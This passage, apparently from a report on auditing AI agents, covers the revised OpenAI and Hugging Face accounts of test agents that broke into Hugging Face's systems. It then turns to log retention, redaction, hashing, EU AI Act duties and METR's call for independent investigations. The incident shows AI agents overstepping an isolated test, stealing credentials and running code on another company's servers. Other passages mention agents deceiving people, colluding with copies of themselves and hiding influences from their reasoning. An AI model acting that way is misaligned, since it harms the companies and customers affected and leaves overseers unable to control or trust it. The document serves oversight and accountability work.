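OpenAI and Hugging Face linked their investigations on 20 July. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them during its own response. Its evidence also included the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls the cancelled credentials his favourite detail. They served as a shared identifier that let the two companies recognise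 that their separate logs described one event. The companies recognised this nine days after the agents had entered Hugging Face's production systems, and doing so required one company to ask the other.

### Corrections to the public accounts

Both companies revised their statements as the evidence improved. Hugging Face had to clarify that the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, and that the agents spent about two and a half days inside its systems. It also withdrew wording that implied the agents had obtained answer keys, and now says only that the names and files of five customer datasets suggested a connection to the benchmark. On 30 July, it added that ExploitGym's maintainers had played no part in OpenAI's tests.

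OpenAI's account changed more. OpenAI first said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the alert on 19 July, but OpenAI connected the alert to Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. The contact over the credentials helped confirm the link. In late July, OpenAI added that its agents had used four accounts on four other services (Quartz, 2026).

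OpenAI's description of the models also changed. It first referred to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which it later called an internal-only prototype. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said none of the models that exploited Hugging Face were intended for public release. But according to the August report, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, executed code on a Hugging Face server. OpenAI's explanation is that the tested version had fewer safeguards than the public one.

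Dubach rightly argues that such changes are normal in an investigation as long as each correction has a date and a reason. These details matter to anyone who acted on an earlier version. For example, a Hugging Face customer who read in July that the agents had taken answer keys would need to know that the company no longer claims this and that the outside investigators later found a different motive.

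## How much to keep and who may examine it

Keeping an archive like the 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack is a security risk, because anyone who breaks into it gets everything the transcripts contain. Agent transcripts may include credentials that an agent stole, or customer records, salaries and unreleased code that it handled during ordinary office work.

People who want companies to keep less can add that most runs never lead to an incident, so the company takes a privacy risk on every run to have records of the few that do. Suppose Dana's agent had printed 50 rows of `customers_v2` to check what the table was. The log would contain a second copy of those customers' details, probably under looser access rules than the database. If one of those customers later asked the company to erase their data, someone would have to find that copy too.

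Detailed records also expose the people who work with agents. The approval log shows that Lee took two minutes and 23 seconds to approve the request. A reviewer would want to know that, but a manager could use the same field to rank every engineer by speed. Shi and DiFranzo cite research in which record-keeping for accountability raised concerns about surveillance and met resistance. Engineers who feel watched might start discussing doubtful approvals by phone, which would leave reviewers with less evidence.

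Giving the records to trustworthy outsiders gives attackers another target. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used it to run up charges on public models. In May, attackers probed its public-facing systems and tried and failed to get internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes that the attackers reached no sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near misses and increased its spending on security.

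These are good reasons to limit who reads the records and how long they are kept, but weaker reasons not to make them, because even a routine detail like the table listing can turn out to matter. Several designs try to keep such details available while reducing the harm they can do.

### Redaction, separate keys and expiry dates

Redaction removes the sensitive parts of a record and keeps the rest. Redacting passwords loses little, since reviewers rarely need to read them. But if the software redacts a record before saving it, nobody can recover what was removed by mistake. A filter meant to remove customer data might well have blanked out the name `customers_v2`.

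A more careful filter replaces each value with a consistent label, so one account number becomes "ACCOUNT-7" wherever it appears. In the simulated bank that Yun and colleagues used, a reviewer could still check whether the account an agent paid had appeared in an earlier document. The company would have to protect the list that matches labels to account numbers.

The company can postpone the choice by saving everything in encrypted form and giving the key to someone else, such as an outside auditor, who releases it only after an incident. Losing the key has the same effect as deleting the records. If each customer's content has its own key, the company can therefore make every encrypted copy of that content unreadable by destroying the key. The hash chain can still be verified afterward if the software computed the hashes from the encrypted text.

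Access can also depend on a person's role. Shi and DiFranzo argue that one trace rarely suits every audience, and recommend separate views connected to the same action identifier and source record. For the deleted table, the views might look like this:

| Reader | What they would see |
|---|---|
| Developer debugging the agent | The full run, including errors and the state of the database |
| Operator on duty | Current warnings and any request waiting for approval |
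| Auditor | Where each record came from, the version of DB-7 in force, the agent's permissions and Lee's decision |
| Dana | What the agent changed and what she can still undo |
| A customer in the table | What happened to their data, on whose authority, which company is responsible and how to seek a correction |

An administrator who assigns the roles can often give themselves the auditor's view, so the company should also log who opens the transcripts. The agent doesn't need access to old transcripts. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a practitioner's guide, recommends giving the software that runs the agent a credential that can add records but can't read, change or delete them. Reviewers would use a different credential. An attacker who hijacked the agent then couldn't use its credential to read the archive.

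The simplest way to limit the risk is to delete records quickly unless someone orders a hold. A cockpit voice recorder works in much the same way, recording over old audio until someone stops it after an accident. But an AI incident can be harder to notice than a plane crash. OpenAI took 91 days from its agents' first file in Artifactory to connect them to Hugging Face. If it had deleted all records after 30 days, those from the first two months would already have been gone.

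The model provider's copy may expire on a different schedule from the customer's. According to Darinor, OpenAI's published default is to keep API data for 30 days, or not at all for customers with zero-data-retention terms. A hospital might sensibly choose zero retention, but its own copy would then be the only one. That copy may not include readable reasoning, as with Codex, where the reasoning is encrypted. Terms can differ between products and change, so a company should check its contract before relying on the provider's copy.

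### Storing a hash in place of the text

If a system records only hashes of inputs and outputs, as Sharif's design does, a reviewer who finds an old backup of the runbook can confirm that the agent read exactly that version.

If nobody kept a copy of the page, the hash doesn't contain enough information to rebuild it, since a hash is the same length whether the original was one word or a whole book. A reviewer could hash today's runbook and learn from a different result that the page has changed since the run, but not whether someone had rewritten the description of `customers_v2` or removed a space.

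Darinor recommends saving the full snapshot as well. If storage is tight, the guide suggests hashing everything and keeping the text of whatever would be hardest to recover, especially search results and entries from the agent's memory. That advice is sensible, but the guide is less convincing when it suggests that a reviewer can reconstruct the decision from a hash of the context and the tool definitions if the provider withholds the reasoning. The reviewer would need the context itself, and even then a rerun could only show what the model tends to do.

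Hashing also hides less than it appears to, because anyone can hash a list of guesses and look for a match, even though the function can't be reversed. The table uses a rate of a billion guesses a second, which a single modern graphics card can reach.

| Hashed value | Possible values | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| "Approved" or "denied" | 2 | Effectively none |
| A date of birth in the past 100 years | About 36,500 | Under a millisecond |
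| A ten-digit phone number | 10 billion | 10 seconds |
| A random 128-bit access token | About 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²² years |

A hash of a long prompt is usually safe because an attacker would have to guess every character. But if a company uses the same template for every customer and changes only the phone number, an attacker who knows the template only has to guess the phone number.

To prevent this, the software can add a long random value to the text before hashing it, and store that value with the text, away from the log. A reviewer who has the text and the value can check the hash, but a thief who has only the log can't test guesses about the text. When the company deletes the text, it should delete the random value too.

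Leaving out the random value can be better for access tokens. If the tokens were long and random, OpenAI and Hugging Face could have matched the stolen credentials in their records by comparing plain hashes, without either company storing a working token. If each company had added its own random value, the hashes would not have matched.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets a minimum for some of these choices, mainly for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used in certain regulated products and in listed areas such as biometric identification and the administration of justice. An agent that cleans up a company's database probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so these articles might not require Dana's company to keep any logs.

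A law called the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
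| 19 | The provider must keep those logs for at least six months, to the extent that it controls them |
| 21 | The provider must give a competent authority access to logs it controls, after a reasoned request |
| 26 | The deployer must also keep logs it controls for at least six months, and must report serious incidents to the provider first and then to others, including the authorities |
| 73 | The provider must report serious incidents to the national authority |

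Article 12(2) lists three purposes for which the system must be able to record relevant events, rather than the fields a log must contain. The first is to identify situations in which the system might present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. The second is to help the provider monitor the system after its release, and the third is to help the deployer monitor its operation.

Article 12 lists specific fields only in paragraph 3, which covers remote biometric identification. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Under a similar rule for approvals, Dana's central log would have included the missing approver. Sharif's draft requires high-risk systems to write an authorisation record before any action outside the agent, but Article 12 does not.

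Other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, can replace the six-month minimum with a different period. Providers must keep a system's technical documentation for ten years, so an investigator who arrives a year after an incident might find a full description of how the system should work but no logs of what it did.

The words "under their control" could also mean that neither the company that built an agent nor the one using it has a log to keep, if the model's supplier holds the only readable reasoning trace. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A provider could use that agreement to secure access to reasoning traces, but the article doesn't mention them.

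Article 12 requires "a level of traceability" appropriate to the system's purpose. It doesn't require the records of a run to share an identifier, to be protected against later alteration or to include any reasoning, though a regulator could reasonably interpret traceability as requiring some link between records. Technical standards may eventually be more specific. Until then, a company could try to argue that a log much like the eight lines from the deleted-table case was enough.

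#### Serious incidents and the new dates

A serious incident is one in which a malfunction, or some other incident involving the system, directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

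The word "indirectly" makes good records more important. An agent might describe a table falsely and lead a person to approve a harmful deletion. If the company has no record of the text on the approval screen, it might blame the person and never consider the agent's role.

The amendment postponed the logging duties. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union (2026), Articles 12, 19, 21 and 26 apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in the listed areas, and from 2 August 2028 to those connected with regulated products. Systems on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

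Article 73 is outside the postponed part of the Act, so the general starting date of 2 August 2026 appears to apply. But the amendment also postponed most of the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear how much a provider has to report before December 2027. Before the amendment, the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) notice announced draft guidance on reporting. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft after the amendment.

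The amended Act gives stronger powers to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It can order a company to retain all the data and documents needed to assess compliance, and can fine one that refuses. It can also demand explanations, copy or seal records during an inspection, and appoint independent experts. The retention order is a legal version of the hold after an incident, and it likewise cannot restore a log that has already expired.

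Even these powers might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack. The Act excludes research and testing on models before they are placed on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model in what OpenAI meant to be an isolated test. A lawyer could argue that the test took place in real-world conditions once the agents reached the internet, but the exclusion would at least give OpenAI a defence.

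### The auditability principle agreed in Singapore

Voluntary guidance goes further than the Act. In May 2026, AI developers, government safety institutes, academics and civil society groups met in Singapore to set priorities for AI safety research. Their consensus came with ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One is auditability, meaning that authorised people can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run.

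The principle divides the work in three ways:

- **Agent developers** build logging that captures inputs, tool calls, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. They also give users a way to see what the agent did for them.
- **Deployers** adapt the logging to their own use, protect the logs, make tampering detectable and set up alerts.
- **Operators of multi-agent systems**, meaning whoever runs the layer that coordinates the agents, keep the records consistent across agents and organisations.

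In the case of the deleted table, the agent's developer would have had to save the runbook text, and Dana's company would have had to make sure any change to the log could be detected. If Dana's agent had passed the deletion to an agent at another company, whoever coordinated the two would have had to make sure a reviewer could join their logs.

This division is sensible, but it gives no specific duty to the company that supplies the model, which may hold the only readable copy of the reasoning. The agent's developer can't log text it never receives. Developers would also have to record how retrieved documents influenced a decision. They can save the documents and what the model wrote about them, but the hint experiments show a model may not mention the influence that mattered.

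The guidance also describes regulators as converging on automatic, tamper-evident audit trails, and cites Article 12 as an example. Article 12 requires automatic recording but not tamper-evidence, so a company would have to make its records tamper-evident by choice or under some other rule.

### How much access investigators should get

The principle does not specify who the "authorised people" are. METR proposed an answer for serious incidents on 28 July 2026, the day before its staff first visited OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log misbehaviour by agents systematically and investigate the worst cases in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them thoroughly.

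METR's questions cover more than what happened in one run. Investigators would ask whether the agent deceived people or colluded with other copies of the model, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would also try to trace the behaviour back to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause. The table lists the access METR wants and the reasons a developer might give for refusing it.

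| Access | What investigators could learn | Why a developer might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Running the models involved | How often the behaviour recurs, and under what conditions | The model may be dangerous or secret |
| Complete transcripts or the agents' environments | What the agents saw, did and wrote | They may contain personal data, credentials and details of security flaws |
| Interviews with staff | Which safeguards were active and who knew about the problem | Answers could be used in a lawsuit |
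| Searching the training data with an AI classifier | How often similar incidents occurred in training | Training methods are trade secrets |

METR adds that researchers could learn still more by removing parts of the training data and studying how the model's behaviour changes. That could be very expensive for a large model, so it is probably realistic only for smaller experiments.

The security objections are serious, but they mostly concern copies leaving the developer's premises. Investigators can work on site, as they did at OpenAI, and could run a dangerous model there under the developer's containment. The attacks on METR's own systems are a good reason to prefer this arrangement. Trade secrets justify limiting what investigators publish more than what they read. The investigators at OpenAI could do little to answer METR's questions about where the behaviour came from, because they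 had no access to the main model or to the earlier incidents in training.

The AI Act lets authorities see a high-risk system's documentation and training data where their work requires it, but they can see source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. Investigators could likewise start with transcripts and ask for the model or its training records if the transcripts left the cause unclear.

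#### The comparison with air accidents

Supporters of independent investigations often cite aviation as a model. Air-accident investigators generally work for a public body separate from the airline and the manufacturer, and they aim to prevent another accident rather than assign blame. The manufacturer helps with technical questions but doesn't control the report. Aviation also collects reports of near misses, so investigators can look for patterns as well as study single accidents. METR's Frontier Risk Report, which The Decoder describes as documenting 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions, is an early step toward a similar collection for AI.

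An AI investigator can repeat an incident hundreds of times under slightly different conditions, which an air-accident investigator can't do with a crash. But aircraft recorders are built to common requirements, while two agents at the same company may keep incompatible logs. METR also has no legal power to demand evidence, so it depends on an invitation from the company it is investigating. The EU's AI Office can demand records and appoint outside experts, but its task is to enforce the AI Act, and a complying company's agent could still cause serious harm.

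Separating prevention from blame would also help with the surveillance problem. Lee might be more willing to admit skimming the approval screen if the company couldn't use the admission in a disciplinary hearing. The AI Act has a narrower protection of this kind, which lets the AI Office use information it collects under its new supervisory powers only for the purposes of the Act. The customers who lost their data would still want to know who was responsible, and a court would probably need its own access to the records.

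The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests narrower early ones to establish basic facts. The records have to be kept until the full investigation ends. If OpenAI had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, those from 11 July, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, would have disappeared on 10 August, six days before the outside investigators' last visit ended.
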